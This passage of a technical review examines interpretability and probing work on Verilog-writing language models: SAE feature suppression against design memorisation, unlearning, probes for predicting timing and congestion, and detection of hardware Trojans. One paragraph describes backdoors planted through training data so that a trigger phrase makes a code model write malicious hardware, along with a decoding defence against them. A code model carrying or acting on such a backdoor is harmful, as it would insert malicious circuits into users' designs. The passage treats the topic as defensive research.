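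The stronger claim, that a model knows when its own Verilog is going wrong, also faces a problem of timing. CASS-RTL takes its activations from the end-of-text token, after the last line of a design, and MeltRTL trains its probes on modules collected from public repositories. A signal found this way might help a model review finished code. To support the stronger claim, the signal would have to appear while the model is writing the faulty line, and differ from the signal for a correct line in an equally difficult design.

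## Can features tied to particular hardware designs be isolated?

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own chip designs wants the model to learn from them without revealing them. The University of Central Florida group that developed MeltRTL and CASS-RTL tried to prevent such leaks with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They looked for features that encode protected designs the model had memorized, and weakened those features during generation.

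### When does a resemblance show memory?

A model has memorised a design if it can reproduce the design because it was trained on it. A long word-for-word match is usually good evidence that a model has memorised ordinary prose, but a copy of a hardware design may share few words with the original. For example, the two versions of `reg8`, one with an `if` statement and one on a single line, describe the same circuit, so anyone who obtains either has the whole design.

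A close match can also arise without copying. Almost any model can write the register `reg8`, so a company that owns an identical one loses nothing when a model produces it. Every correct circuit for AES, a public encryption standard, computes the same function, so matching circuit outputs alone don't show copying. Researchers therefore need to know whether the code a model writes is closer to a design than it would have been without training on that design.

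To measure the problem, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLeaky*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open general-purpose model, on RTLCoder's training data and 703 modules from their own chip projects, about a third of them cryptographic accelerators. They compared the model's output with the original in-house modules, under worst-case assumptions about what a user knows. A plagiarism detector compared the structure of the code, and up to 38% of the generated modules scored at least 60% similarity. An equivalence checker compared the behaviour of ports and registers and matched 18.3% to 46.5% of them across 27 combinations of training and sampling settings, with an average of 32.2%.

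Wang and colleagues do not report these figures for a model that never saw the designs, but their test of code quality provides a baseline. An answer passed if at least 80% of its ports and registers matched the in-house module. With the best settings, pass@10 was 40.0% when the training data included the in-house designs and 28.8% when it did not. Much of the resemblance therefore requires no memory of the in-house code, and they note that most of their components follow earlier published designs to some degree.

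They also tried logic locking, which rewrites a circuit so that it works properly only with a secret key. Training on locked designs lowered the equivalence measure by almost 10 points on average. In the best model, it also lowered code quality by an average of 10.8 points, whereas training on the unlocked designs had raised it by 4.8 to 11.3 points, depending on the number of attempts.

The same group tested machine unlearning, which trains a model further to remove the influence of chosen examples. In *SALAD* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), the general objective is

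$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the prediction error on examples to keep, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is the error on examples to forget, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. They applied six versions of unlearning to a model trained on the 703 designs and measured ROUGE-L recall, the share of the original's tokens that the model's answer contains in the same order.

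This time the experiment included a clean model that had never trained on the designs. It scored 37.9%, compared with 45.1% for the model that had, so training on the designs added about seven points. One unlearning method lowered the score to 36.2%, close to the clean model. Another, gradient difference, lowered it to 0.5%, which suggests that it removed more than the designs, because a model that has forgotten a design should still write the port declarations and common code that a clean model would write. In a related experiment on a model trained on benchmark problems, gradient difference left a pass@1 of 14% on VerilogEval, compared with 38% for the clean model.

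### How CircuitGuard selects and suppresses features

In *CircuitGuard*, Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues (2025) change a model's activations during generation, rather than its weights as unlearning does. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 modules from public sources. About 1,700 were ordinary designs, such as adders, simple controllers and standard benchmark circuits. The other 300, marked "proprietary" to stand in for a company's secrets, were mainly the sort of designs that companies protect, including cryptographic cores and specialised accelerators. They kept another 100 modules out of the fine-tuning.

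They then ran 100 of the marked modules and the 100 unseen modules through the model and trained an SAE at each layer, with the same loss as the plain SAE described earlier. If $z_{\ell,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and a bar stands for its average over a group of modules, they scored each feature by

$$\Delta_{\ell,i} = \big|\,\bar z_{\ell,i}^{\text{ marked}} - \bar z_{\ell,i}^{\text{ unseen}}\,\big|.$$

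A feature counted as "memorization-critical" if this difference exceeded a threshold. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a feature that is more active on the unseen modules can also qualify, even though it is very unlikely to reflect memorization of the marked ones.

Mashnoor and colleagues found 275 features tied to particular hardware designs in layers 18 to 28, about 0.15% of the features in those layers. Their percentages imply 16,384 features per layer, or 180,224 in total. They say roughly 60% of the selected features lie in layers 23 to 27, but their counts add up to 150 of 275, or 55%. An even spread would put 45% there, so the concentration is mild. They list the model as having 28 layers, but Llama 3.1 8B has 32, so the search left out the last four layers as well as the first 17.

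During generation, the method multiplies each selected feature by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and decodes the result. In the simplest version, the decoded vector replaces the original activation, which also introduces the SAE's reconstruction errors at every steered layer. Later in the paper they describe a "decode-difference" version that combines the change with the original activation. With a linear decoder, this would amount to

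$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - \alpha\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}_\ell} z_{\ell,i}\,d_{\ell,i},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the original activation at layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{M}_\ell$ is the set of features selected there, and $d_{\ell,i}$ is the direction of feature $i$. This version leaves everything else in the activation unchanged.

The definition limits $\alpha$ to values between 0 and 1, but the experiments go up to 1.5. At 1.5, the method subtracts one and a half times a feature's contribution, which leaves half of it with the opposite sign. Results for $\alpha$ above 1 therefore show the effect of steering the model away from a feature rather than removing it.

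### What suppression does to the code

Mashnoor and colleagues report up to an 80% reduction in similarity to the protected designs. Their measure compares vectors that combine a general text embedding with counts of syntax elements, ports, operators, naming habits and other properties. It doesn't check whether two designs are functionally equivalent, although they motivate the work by noting that very different code can describe the same hardware. Renaming every signal would lower the score without protecting the circuit, and generating meaningless code would also lower it.

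Quality scores help to separate these possibilities. On a scale from 1 to 10, the base model averaged 6.40 and the fine-tuned model 7.37. Four of the listed settings reduced similarity by 80%. Three of them scored about 6 for quality, below the base model's average. The fourth, a routing design, scored 7.5.

For functional correctness, the base model scored 24%, the fine-tuned model 42%, and the fine-tuned model with steering 36%. Steering kept two thirds of this gain from fine-tuning, but only about a third of the gain in average quality, which fell to 6.75. The paper does not name the test problems or say how many there were. With 50 problems, the six-point drop in correctness would be three designs, too few to estimate the effect of steering well. The paper also does not report the similarity reduction at the 36% score, so it is unclear how much protection came with the six-point drop.

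The adaptive version of the method makes it harder to judge how much the method lowers code quality. It generates code at several strengths and keeps the answer with the highest quality score. Because the selection doesn't take similarity to a protected design into account, it will tend to favour whichever strength disturbs the model least.

The number of features that must be suppressed to change a design appears to depend on the type of circuit. Suppressing 50 features changed sequential designs by nearly 80%. Combinational designs passed 50% change at around 100 features, and routing designs changed substantially only after 120. The features that stood out also came from different layers: 23 to 26 for complex combinational logic, 20 to 24 for sequential logic, and 25 to 27 for routing.

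But individual results vary widely. In one routing result, only 20 features at strength 1.3 produced an 80% change. For sequential designs, 20 features at strength 0.9 produced an 80% change in one result, while 30 features at strength 1.4 produced about 60% in another. Mashnoor and colleagues tested randomly selected samples, so some of the apparent differences between circuit types may be differences between samples.

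Their explanation for the sequential result also weakens the claim about memory. They say that sequential designs depend on precise state transitions, and that suppressing the features easily disrupts them. If so, the features help the model write working counters and shift registers, and the code no longer resembles the original because suppression has broken it.

### Memory of a design, or recognition of its type?

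The model was fine-tuned on the marked modules but not on the unseen ones. The marked modules were also chosen for being cryptographic cores, accelerators and similar designs, while the paper does not say which types of design the 100 unseen modules contain. A feature that responds to any cryptographic circuit would pass the selection test if the unseen set had fewer such circuits, even if the model had memorized none of the marked modules.

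The following invented example shows the average strength of three features in four groups of 100 modules. One feature responds to cryptography, another to any module from the fine-tuning data, and the third only to a particular AES core that the model has memorised. The last column is the difference that CircuitGuard's rule would compute if all the unseen modules were ordinary.

| Feature responds to | Cryptographic, trained on | Cryptographic, unseen | Ordinary, trained on | Ordinary, unseen | Difference found |
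|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cryptography | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning data | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| One AES core | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

The rule cannot distinguish the first two features, and it misses the third. The feature for the AES core is as strong on its own design as the others are, but averaging over 100 modules divides its strength by 100. The rule therefore favours features that many protected designs share over features that identify a single design. In the clearest example, a feature in layer 20 separates the trained modules from the unseen ones almost completely. The 100 trained modules are different designs, so this feature must respond to something they share, which could be their type, their formatting or the fact that the model was trained on them.

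The 1,700 ordinary modules from the fine-tuning data would already help, because a feature that reflects memory should be more active on them than on similar modules the model was not trained on. A better experiment would randomly divide the 300 marked designs before fine-tuning and train on only half of them. The two halves would contain the same types of design on average, so a consistent difference between them would have to come from training. To find a feature tied to a single design, the researcher could train a second model without that design and compare how the two models process it. Suppressing the feature should then make the first model less likely to reproduce that AES core but still able to write a different working AES core.

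Even this comparison would show only what the fine-tuning added. All the modules came from public sources, so the "unseen" ones may have been in Llama's original training data. In *SALAD*, two contamination tests on a clean model flagged 39% and 91% of a set of designs from public GitHub repositories. These results differ too much to give a reliable rate, but both suggest that some public designs were already in the model's training data.

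Some of the features could also be responding to particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines features that researchers had selected by comparing reasoning text with other text. Such features may respond to words such as "wait" and "but", so the paper tests this by inserting a few of these words into text without reasoning. The same test would work in Verilog. A researcher could name the signals in a simple counter `sbox` and `round_key`, terms from encryption hardware, and check whether a supposed memory feature becomes active.

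Chance is another possible explanation. If each irrelevant feature had a 0.15% chance of passing the selection threshold, about 270 of the 180,224 features would pass even if none were related to memory. The paper does not give the threshold. The nearly complete separation in layer 20 makes it unlikely that every selected feature is noise, but it does not show how many of the 275 are real. Choosing features on half of the modules and testing them on the other half would give an estimate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries in such searches.

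### Figures that do not agree

The paper's main analysis selects 275 features, but its description of adaptive steering gives 1,552 across the same number of layers. A lower threshold could explain the larger figure, but Mashnoor and colleagues do not say so or specify which set they used to measure correctness.

The claims about transfer between types of circuit are harder to reconcile. According to the abstract, features found on one type are 78% to 85% effective on another. In the main text, features found on combinational logic are 85% effective on sequential circuits and 78% effective on arithmetic units. The main text then gives "successful transfer rates" of 12% to 15%, but the table it cites lists rates of 0.12% to 0.15%.

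The table's percentages are its feature counts divided by all 180,224 features. In one test, 262 features "transferred", which gives 0.15%, and the same calculation reproduces the other seven rates. So the table measures how many features met some criterion on the new type of circuit, not how much the similarity of the code fell. As a share of the 275 selected features, the counts would be between 76% and 100%, which does not match 78% to 85% either. According to the caption, the omitted column for suppressed features contained only zeros, so the table offers no evidence that suppression worked on the new circuits.

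If the high transfer figures are right, they count against the idea that these features store particular designs, since suppressing a memory of one multiplier should have little effect on a counter. Mashnoor and colleagues conclude that the features capture general patterns rather than category-specific implementations. A model needs general patterns to write new hardware, which would explain why suppressing them also lowers quality.

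### Are SAE features the right units?

CircuitGuard's interpretation also assumes that an SAE divides the model's activations into parts that the model actually uses. Several results from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features to test which ones SAEs would recover. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common.

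An SAE may not learn a feature for an individual memorized design, because the feature would rarely be active. A feature for one AES core, for example, would be active on one module in 2,000 in CircuitGuard's fine-tuning data, so leaving it out would reduce the SAE's reconstruction accuracy very little.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on two real language models, including Llama-3-8B, and compared them with versions whose key parts were fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting points. These versions did almost as well as normal SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily a language model could explain the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. An SAE's features can therefore be easy to explain and useful for changing the model's behaviour even when the SAE has learned little about which directions the model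 uses.

A natural control for CircuitGuard would be to suppress the same number of features from one of these partly random SAEs, or features with similar activity that the selection rule did not choose. If this reduced similarity and correctness as much as suppressing the selected features did, the selected features would have no special connection with memorization. Mashnoor and colleagues report neither control.

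The amount of training data matters too. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens for each SAE. The description of CircuitGuard suggests that its SAEs were trained on the 200 selected modules, which would total only 400,000 tokens at 2,000 per module. Other researchers have found that SAE features depend on the random starting values, so retraining the SAEs could produce a different list of 275 features. A researcher should check that features with the same role reappear before treating any of them as part of the model.

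SAEs can still be useful despite these problems. A feature can be a convenient detector even if it is not a natural unit of the model, and a direction that reliably prevented copying would be useful in practice whatever it represented. The evidence would have to come from the behaviour of the code, as with the SAE features for software correctness, where the effects of steering were more informative than the labels.

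### Have public SAEs been tried on hardware code?

CircuitGuard appears to be the only published study that applies SAEs to a model writing an HDL. Researchers could run others without training their own SAEs, since *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides them for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. It does not cover Qwen2.5-Coder, the model used in most of the steering work on Verilog. The three code benchmarks it compares, MBPP, EvalPlus and MultiPL-E, all test software. They activate many of the same features, but the comparison doesn't show whether Verilog would activate them too.

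Llama Scope is more directly useful here because it covers the base model that CircuitGuard fine-tuned. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists Llama Scope's training data as SlimPajama, a general text collection. A researcher could run CircuitGuard's marked and unseen modules through the original Llama 3.1 8B and look for Llama Scope features that separate them. These features could not result from the fine-tuning. If they separated the two sets as well as CircuitGuard's features do, recognition of design types would be the more likely explanation.

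The researcher would need to check that a public SAE can represent Verilog before interpreting its features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much of the variation in activations several public SAEs fail to reconstruct on English text from Wikipedia. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, two SAEs of the same size failed to reconstruct 19% and 23%. The figure for Verilog could be higher, since most of these SAEs were trained on general text. The unreconstructed variation could also matter more in Verilog, because a small detail such as the `<` in `<=` can change the circuit.

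## What can be predicted about a chip from a model's activations?

A Verilog model's activations can be useful to engineers even if nobody knows what they mean. Engineers only find out for certain whether a design is too slow or too large after synthesis, placement and routing, which can take hours or days. To estimate this earlier, several groups have run Verilog through a language model and trained a much smaller predictor, in effect a probe, on its activations.

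### Slack and congestion

A signal has one clock period to travel from one register to the next. At 1 GHz, that is 1 nanosecond. If the logic between two registers takes 1.2 nanoseconds, the path has a slack of −0.2 nanoseconds, and the second register may store a wrong value. A module's worst negative slack (WNS) is the slack of its slowest path, and engineers try to raise it to zero or above.

Routing congestion happens when too many wires have to pass through the same small area of the chip. Wires can cross on different metal layers, but if those layers fill up, the tools have to place the gates again or an engineer has to rewrite the RTL. A short line of RTL can cause congestion. If `mem` is an array of 1,024 registers, each 32 bits wide, then `assign y = mem[addr];` brings 32,768 wires together.

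### The same activations with and without a teacher

Moravej, Bodhe and colleagues (2024), in *The Graph's Apprentice*, predicted the area and delay a circuit would have after synthesis. They ran about 16,000 modules through a language model, averaged the activations over each module's tokens, and trained a small network on the averages. They did this with CodeV, which has extra training on Verilog, and with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a general code model.

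They also trained a teacher, a graph neural network that reads the circuit as a graph of small logic blocks, which a synthesis tool produces. In their full method, VeriDistill, the predictor learns to match both the true value $y$ and the teacher's internal vector for the same circuit:

$$\alpha(\hat y - y)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|z_{\text{text}} - z_{\text{graph}}\|^2.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the prediction, $z_{\text{text}}$ and $z_{\text{graph}}$ are the last hidden layers of the predictor and the teacher, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. After training, the predictor needs only the Verilog as input. The table gives R², the share of the variation between circuits that the predictions explain.

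| Input to the predictor | Teacher used | R², area | R², delay |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Syntax tree, as a graph | No | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Syntax tree, as a graph | Yes | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek activations | No | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| CodeV activations | No | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek activations | Yes | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| CodeV activations | Yes | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Synthesised circuit (the teacher itself) | – | 0.96 | 0.95 |

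A predictor trained on the activations without the teacher estimates area and delay less accurately than one trained on the syntax tree, which any Verilog parser can produce. Adding the teacher makes the activation-based predictor much more accurate. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so the activations already contained the information that the weaker predictor failed to extract. A probe may therefore score poorly because of how it was trained. The predictors trained with a teacher also used a different learning-rate schedule, but the same change hardly helped the syntax-tree network, so the schedule probably explains little of the gain.

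CodeV leads DeepSeek when the predictors have no teacher, which Moravej and colleagues attribute to CodeV's Verilog training. But this version of CodeV is based on CodeLlama, not DeepSeek, so the two models differ in much more than Verilog training. The lead also disappears once both predictors have a teacher.

The predictor does much worse on unfamiliar circuits. Without further training, Moravej and colleagues applied it to 23 designs from the OpenABCD collection, most of them larger than the training modules. The average error in the logarithm of area was 2.07 with the teacher and 3.03 without, compared with about 0.50 on the original test set. If these are natural logarithms, as the circuit sizes suggest, a typical estimate with the teacher was wrong by a factor of about eight. The average error for delay was 0.55 with the teacher.

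Guessing the median of the 23 true values for every circuit would give smaller errors than the predictor's, 1.54 for area and 0.37 for delay. The comparison is unfair because computing that median requires knowing the true values, but it shows that the predictor had not learned a general rule connecting Verilog to area and delay.

### What a circuit graph adds to the text

*CircuitFusion* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines text and graphs more thoroughly. It divides a design by its hardware structure rather than by the order of lines in the file, making one sub-circuit per register with all the logic that computes that register's next value. Each sub-circuit is represented by its Verilog code, a graph of its operators, and an English summary written by GPT-4. A frozen general text model encodes the Verilog, and trained networks encode the graph and the summary and merge all three encodings.

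During training, CircuitFusion learns to give similar vectors to functionally equivalent circuits with different structures, and to match each sub-circuit with its synthesised version. It then predicts the slack of individual registers and, for whole designs, worst and total negative slack, power and area. Fang and colleagues trained on 33 complete designs and tested on 8 others, so no test design contributed sub-circuits to the training set.

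| Property of the whole design | Error, code text alone | Error, CircuitFusion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Worst negative slack | 17% | 11% |
| Total negative slack | 55% | 15% |
| Power | 44% | 13% |
| Area | 24% | 11% |

The text-only figures come from NV-Embed, the model that CircuitFusion uses to encode code. With only eight test designs, some of the differences are uncertain. For WNS, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.49 for NV-Embed (95% confidence interval roughly −0.3 to 0.9) and 0.91 for CircuitFusion (roughly 0.6 to 1.0), and the intervals overlap. Three encoders made for software also did poorly, but they could read only the first 1,024 tokens.

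Fang and colleagues also tested the vectors without training a predictor on them. For each new sub-circuit, they found the known sub-circuit with the most similar vector and used its measured properties as the prediction. The error for area was 35% with CircuitFusion and 87% to 90% with the text and software encoders, which evidently produce similar vectors for circuits that differ a lot in size. None of the encoders was a model that writes Verilog, so an HDL model's activations might group circuits better.

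*Beyond Tokens* (2025) makes a similar criticism, arguing that language-model activations overlook a design's structure. It reports that using only a graph of the design's control and data flow gives better predictions than VeriDistill. VeriDistill's results suggest that the problem lies partly in how the predictor is trained, since it extracted much more from the same activations when a graph network guided its training.

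### Which line causes the problem?

An engineer who learns that a module is too slow still has to find the responsible code. Hemadri, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLoC*, predict timing and congestion problems for individual lines, using CL-Verilog, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Verilog:

1. They run each line through the model by itself and average the activations over its tokens. The main text describes these as penultimate-layer activations, while an appendix says they come from the last hidden layer.
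2. They run the whole module through the model, average again, and attach this module vector to every line vector.
3. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input, reduces each combined vector to 128 numbers.
4. They add the compressed vectors of neighbouring lines and train boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

The labels come from Synopsys RTL Architect, a commercial tool that produces a physical layout and traces the layout's problems back to lines of RTL. Hemadri and colleagues set a short clock period of 0.25 nanoseconds because the tool reports WNS only when a design misses its timing target.

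The best predictor reached an F1 of 0.86 for lines that cause congestion and 0.95 for lines that cause timing problems. To estimate a module's WNS, VeriLoC predicts the slack of every line and takes the worst. The abstract gives an average error of 4% for this method, compared with 14% for RTL-Timer and 18% for MasterRTL, two earlier methods. The main comparison gives 6% for VeriLoC, 12% for RTL-Timer and 15% for MasterRTL. In both cases, VeriLoC's error is at most half that of the earlier methods. A version that uses only module vectors has an error of 8%, so the line vectors account for part of the improvement.

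Adding neighbouring lines raised the F1 score for congestion prediction from 0.51 to 0.86 with the longest context, apparently two lines on each side. This is partly because two identical lines in one module, such as two copies of `always @(posedge clk) begin`, have the same line vector and the same module vector, so without their neighbours the predictor has to give them the same answer.

Another experiment suggests that the language model does little to relate the lines to each other. When it processed neighbouring lines together, so that its attention heads could connect them, F1 for congestion reached only 0.80. The predictor worked better when the model encoded each line separately and the decision trees combined the results. Processing the lines together should have helped if the model's activations represented how nearby lines interact in the circuit.

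The comparison of layers also suggests that much of the timing information comes from surface features of the text. For whole modules, activations from the second layer gave a timing error of 5.64%, almost the same as the 5.57% from the last layer, although R² rose from 0.77 to 0.89. For congestion, R² was 0.72 at the third layer and 0.74 at the last. At these early layers, the model has done little of the computation needed to represent what a module does. Removing comments, which have no effect on the hardware, lowered F1 for timing from 0.95 to 0.92, so the predictor relies partly on them.

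### One processor on both sides of the split

Hemadri and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their data to training and 20% to testing. Five designs called `black_parrot`, `bp_be_top`, `bp_fe_top`, `bp_multi_top` and `bp_quad` contain 482 of the 788 modules (61%) and 48% of the lines. Judging by their names, these are parts and configurations of one open-source processor, BlackParrot. A four-core version of a processor is likely to reuse most modules of the single-core version, so a random split would put near-copies of the same code in both sets.

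The predictor could then score well by recognising a passage and recalling its label. Longer contexts would also help with this, because five consecutive lines identify a passage much better than one. In the paper's example of useful context, a clocked block becomes a congestion problem when the next line is `maybe_full <= N17;`. The name `N17` looks tool-generated. It contains no information about wiring, but it could help identify a module the predictor has seen before.

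The training and test data may also not have been split by module. The results include a module-level R² for each of the 14 designs, even `aes`, which has only two modules. R² requires at least two test modules, and a random 20% of modules would include both only 4% of the time. The scores may include training modules, or the split may have assigned individual lines, in which case nearly every test line had an immediate neighbour in the training data.

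Hemadri and colleagues report no test on a design entirely absent from training, and they acknowledge that their method needs validation on more diverse code. A simple test would be to keep all five BlackParrot designs out of training and then evaluate the method on them. VeriDistill did poorly on unfamiliar circuits, which is a reason to expect lower scores, though it is a different predictor and predicts different properties.

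### Finding malicious lines

*TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same method to search for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit. A Trojan usually has a trigger, such as a rare input value, and a payload, which may alter results, leak information, block a service or slow the circuit down.

GPT-4.1 added each of these four kinds of Trojan to every one of about 4,000 Verilog designs. A script then removed comments and names that would give the Trojan away. Boosted trees used activations from one of three models fine-tuned on Verilog to predict whether a module contained a Trojan and which lines belonged to it.

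| Method | F1, modules with a Trojan | F1, clean modules |
|---|---:|---:|
| GNN4TJ (graph network) | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| TrojanSAINT (graph network) | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| TrojanLoC with CL-Verilog | 0.99 | 0.96 |

TrojanLoC's advantage over the graph networks is weak evidence that it detects Trojans well. About 80% of the modules contain a Trojan, so a detector that flagged every module would have an F1 of 0.89, slightly above TrojanSAINT's. GPT-4o is a stronger baseline, but it had no labelled examples to learn from, while TrojanLoC's trees had more than 17,000 labelled modules. That difference could explain TrojanLoC's lead over GPT-4o, which Xiao and colleagues take as confirmation that training on hardware code is crucial. A fair test of their claim would train the same trees on a general code model's activations.

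For individual lines, CL-Verilog's F1 was 0.81 when the trees used only the line itself, 0.88 with a five-line window, and 0.89 with both the window and the module vector. The 0.81 is the most surprising, because a counter that triggers an attack and one that ends a data transfer can contain the same line, so the line alone should often be ambiguous. The trees may instead have learned the style of the code GPT-4.1 added. Most of the original code comes from public repositories and textbooks, and removing suspicious names does not remove differences in style.

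The inserted Trojans also appear to be large. If a detector makes $E$ errors in total, an F1 of $F$ for one class implies that it gets

$$\frac{F}{2(1-F)}\,E$$

lines of that class right. With an F1 of 0.89 for Trojan lines and 0.96 for clean lines, that is about 4 correct Trojan lines and 12 correct clean lines for every error. Allowing for rounding, between a fifth and a third of all lines must carry the Trojan label. Xiao and colleagues describe Trojan lines as sparse, but an attacker who added this much code would be taking a considerable risk.

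They also do not say whether they kept the five versions of a design on the same side of their 80/20 split. If the split was random, almost every test module had another version in training. The original lines appear in all five versions, usually with a clean label, while a Trojan's lines appear in only one, so the trees could learn to mark unfamiliar lines as malicious. A researcher could test for this, and for the influence of GPT-4.1's style, by keeping each design's versions together and having GPT-4.1 add harmless logic to some of the clean modules.

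Another control is to rewrite the code without changing its function. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) prompted GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to find 14 Trojans in three designs, then repeated the test after renaming signals, adding redundant logic and restructuring the code. Gemini still detected every Trojan, but all three models located the triggers and payloads less accurately. The same rewrites would show how much TrojanLoC's line scores depend on how the code is written.

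### Information that is available, and information that is used

A predictor can estimate a chip's area accurately from a language model's activations even if the model does not use area when it writes code. After the declaration `reg [63:0] total;`, for example, the model needs to represent the width because later lines have to agree with it. Wider registers take up more space, so a predictor trained on synthesis results can learn to estimate area from the width, even if the model itself does not relate the two.

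Congestion is an even clearer case because, as Hemadri and colleagues point out, the available training data rarely mentions it. They asked GPT-4o to find the lines that cause congestion in ten files, and it never succeeded. GPT-4o is a different and now outdated model, so we can't conclude anything definite about CL-Verilog from its failure. But the result fits the idea that activations contain the information needed for a prediction and the trees learn from the chip design tool how to combine it.

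Several baselines would narrow down what the language model contributes. The simplest is a bag of tokens, which gives the same predictor only the number of times each token occurs. Averaging activations already discards much of the information about token order, so a bag of tokens might do surprisingly well. Moravej and colleagues come closest to this baseline with boosted trees trained on counts and other simple measurements from the syntax tree. The trees had an R² of only 0.26 for area and 0.28 for delay, far below the results from activations. But the reported relative squared errors, 2.90 and 2.56, would imply negative values of R², so the baseline needs repeating.

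Comparing the language model with an untrained copy that has random weights would measure how much training of any kind improves the predictions. Even a random transformer gives different tokens different vectors, so the average of those vectors across a module would still reflect its words and operators. VeriLoC's results from the second and third layers make this comparison particularly important. Korznikov and colleagues also found that partly random SAEs did nearly as well as trained ones, so good scores need not come from training.

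A researcher could isolate the effect of Verilog training by comparing the Verilog model with the general model it was trained from. That general model is CodeLlama for CodeV's CodeLlama version and Llama 2 for CL-Verilog. Neither VeriLoC nor TrojanLoC includes this comparison. Each baseline should have the same predictor, the same amount of tuning, and test designs absent from training. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the predictor rather than the activations.

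Even if the Verilog model won all these comparisons, this would only show what its activations contain, as with the correctness probes on attention heads. To test whether the model uses information about area, a researcher could measure how often it writes each of two equivalent forms. The line `y = s ? a*b : c*d;` describes two multipliers, while `y = (s ? a : c) * (s ? b : d);` needs only one. If a direction in the activations represents area and affects what the model writes, steering towards smaller circuits should make the second form more common without changing what the circuit computes. None of these studies intervenes in the model while it writes.

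## Can a line of generated Verilog be traced to its causes?

An engineer who finds a wrong line in generated Verilog will want to know why the model wrote it. They can use attribution methods to look for possible causes in the words of the specification, the components of the model, and the examples in its training data.

For example, suppose a specification asks for a register with an asynchronous, active-low reset called `rst`.

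```verilog
always @(posedge clk or negedge rst)
    if (!rst) q <= 8'd0;
    else      q <= d;
```

"Active-low" means the register resets when `rst` is 0. Because the reset is asynchronous, the register has to respond as soon as `rst` falls, so the model must write `negedge rst`. An active-high reset would need `posedge rst` and `if (rst)`. After writing `always @(posedge clk or`, the model has to choose between `negedge` and `posedge`, and the correct choice depends on the word "active-low" in the specification.

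### Words of the specification

Researchers can measure a model's choice between `negedge` and `posedge` by the difference between their logits, $\Delta = z_{\text{negedge}} - z_{\text{posedge}}$. If the tokenizer splits these words, researchers compare the logits of the first tokens that differ.

The easiest way to look for the responsible word is to read an attention map, which shows how much weight a head gives to each earlier token. If a head gives "low" a weight of 0.6, that is only weak evidence that the word caused the choice, because the head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from that token. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 adds less to the head's output than one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. By the middle layers, the activation at "low" also contains information that earlier heads copied there from other words. And because there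 are so many heads, a researcher can probably find one that attends to any word they suspect.

Gradient methods estimate how strongly the choice depends on each token. If $e_i$ is the vector with which token $i$ enters the network, a common score is

$$A_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_i}.$$

The derivative describes only a very small change, so the estimate can be badly wrong for a large one, such as replacing "low" with "high".

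A deletion test is a causal test in which the researcher removes a word from the specification and runs the model again. The result depends on what the model does without the word. If most asynchronous resets in its training data are active-low, the model may write `negedge` whenever the specification doesn't state the polarity, and deleting "active-low" would change nothing. Replacing the word with "active-high" avoids this problem. The researcher also has to remove other clues, such as the signal name `rst_n`, where `_n` conventionally marks an active-low signal.

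The closest experiment on Verilog specifications appears to be a defence against backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants through the training data, so that a chosen phrase in a prompt makes the model write malicious hardware. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, trained a small model to reduce a specification to its functional requirements. For example, it shortens "Design an efficient 4-bit shift register with async reset" to "4-bit shift register with async reset". The code model then computes logits for both versions, and the method combines them:

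$$\ell = \ell_{\text{short}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{short}}).$$

Here $D$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of logits, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the method falls back on the short version as $D$ increases. Across three models, the method lowered the attacks' average success rate on VerilogEval from about 89% to 2.16%, which is good evidence that the removed wording had triggered the malicious code.

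The method removes all non-functional wording together, so it does not identify which word is responsible. It also keeps functional words such as "active-low", so it cannot measure their effect. $D$ would be a poor measure of the choice between `negedge` and `posedge` for the reset, because it averages over the whole vocabulary. Suppose replacing "low" with "high" moved the logits of these two tokens by 3.5 each and did not change any others in a vocabulary of 32,000. $D$ would be only 0.03, although the model's choice could reverse.

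Collini and colleagues also studied how prompts affect Verilog generation. They tested 18 models on two benchmarks, but varied whole prompting strategies instead of single words.

### Patching one attention head

Activation patching can locate the components that carry information from the specification to the choice. The researcher runs the model on two specifications that differ only in whether they say "active-low" or "active-high", then repeats the second run with one attention head's output copied from the first. The numbers in this table are invented, and the probabilities assume that the model considers only the two words.

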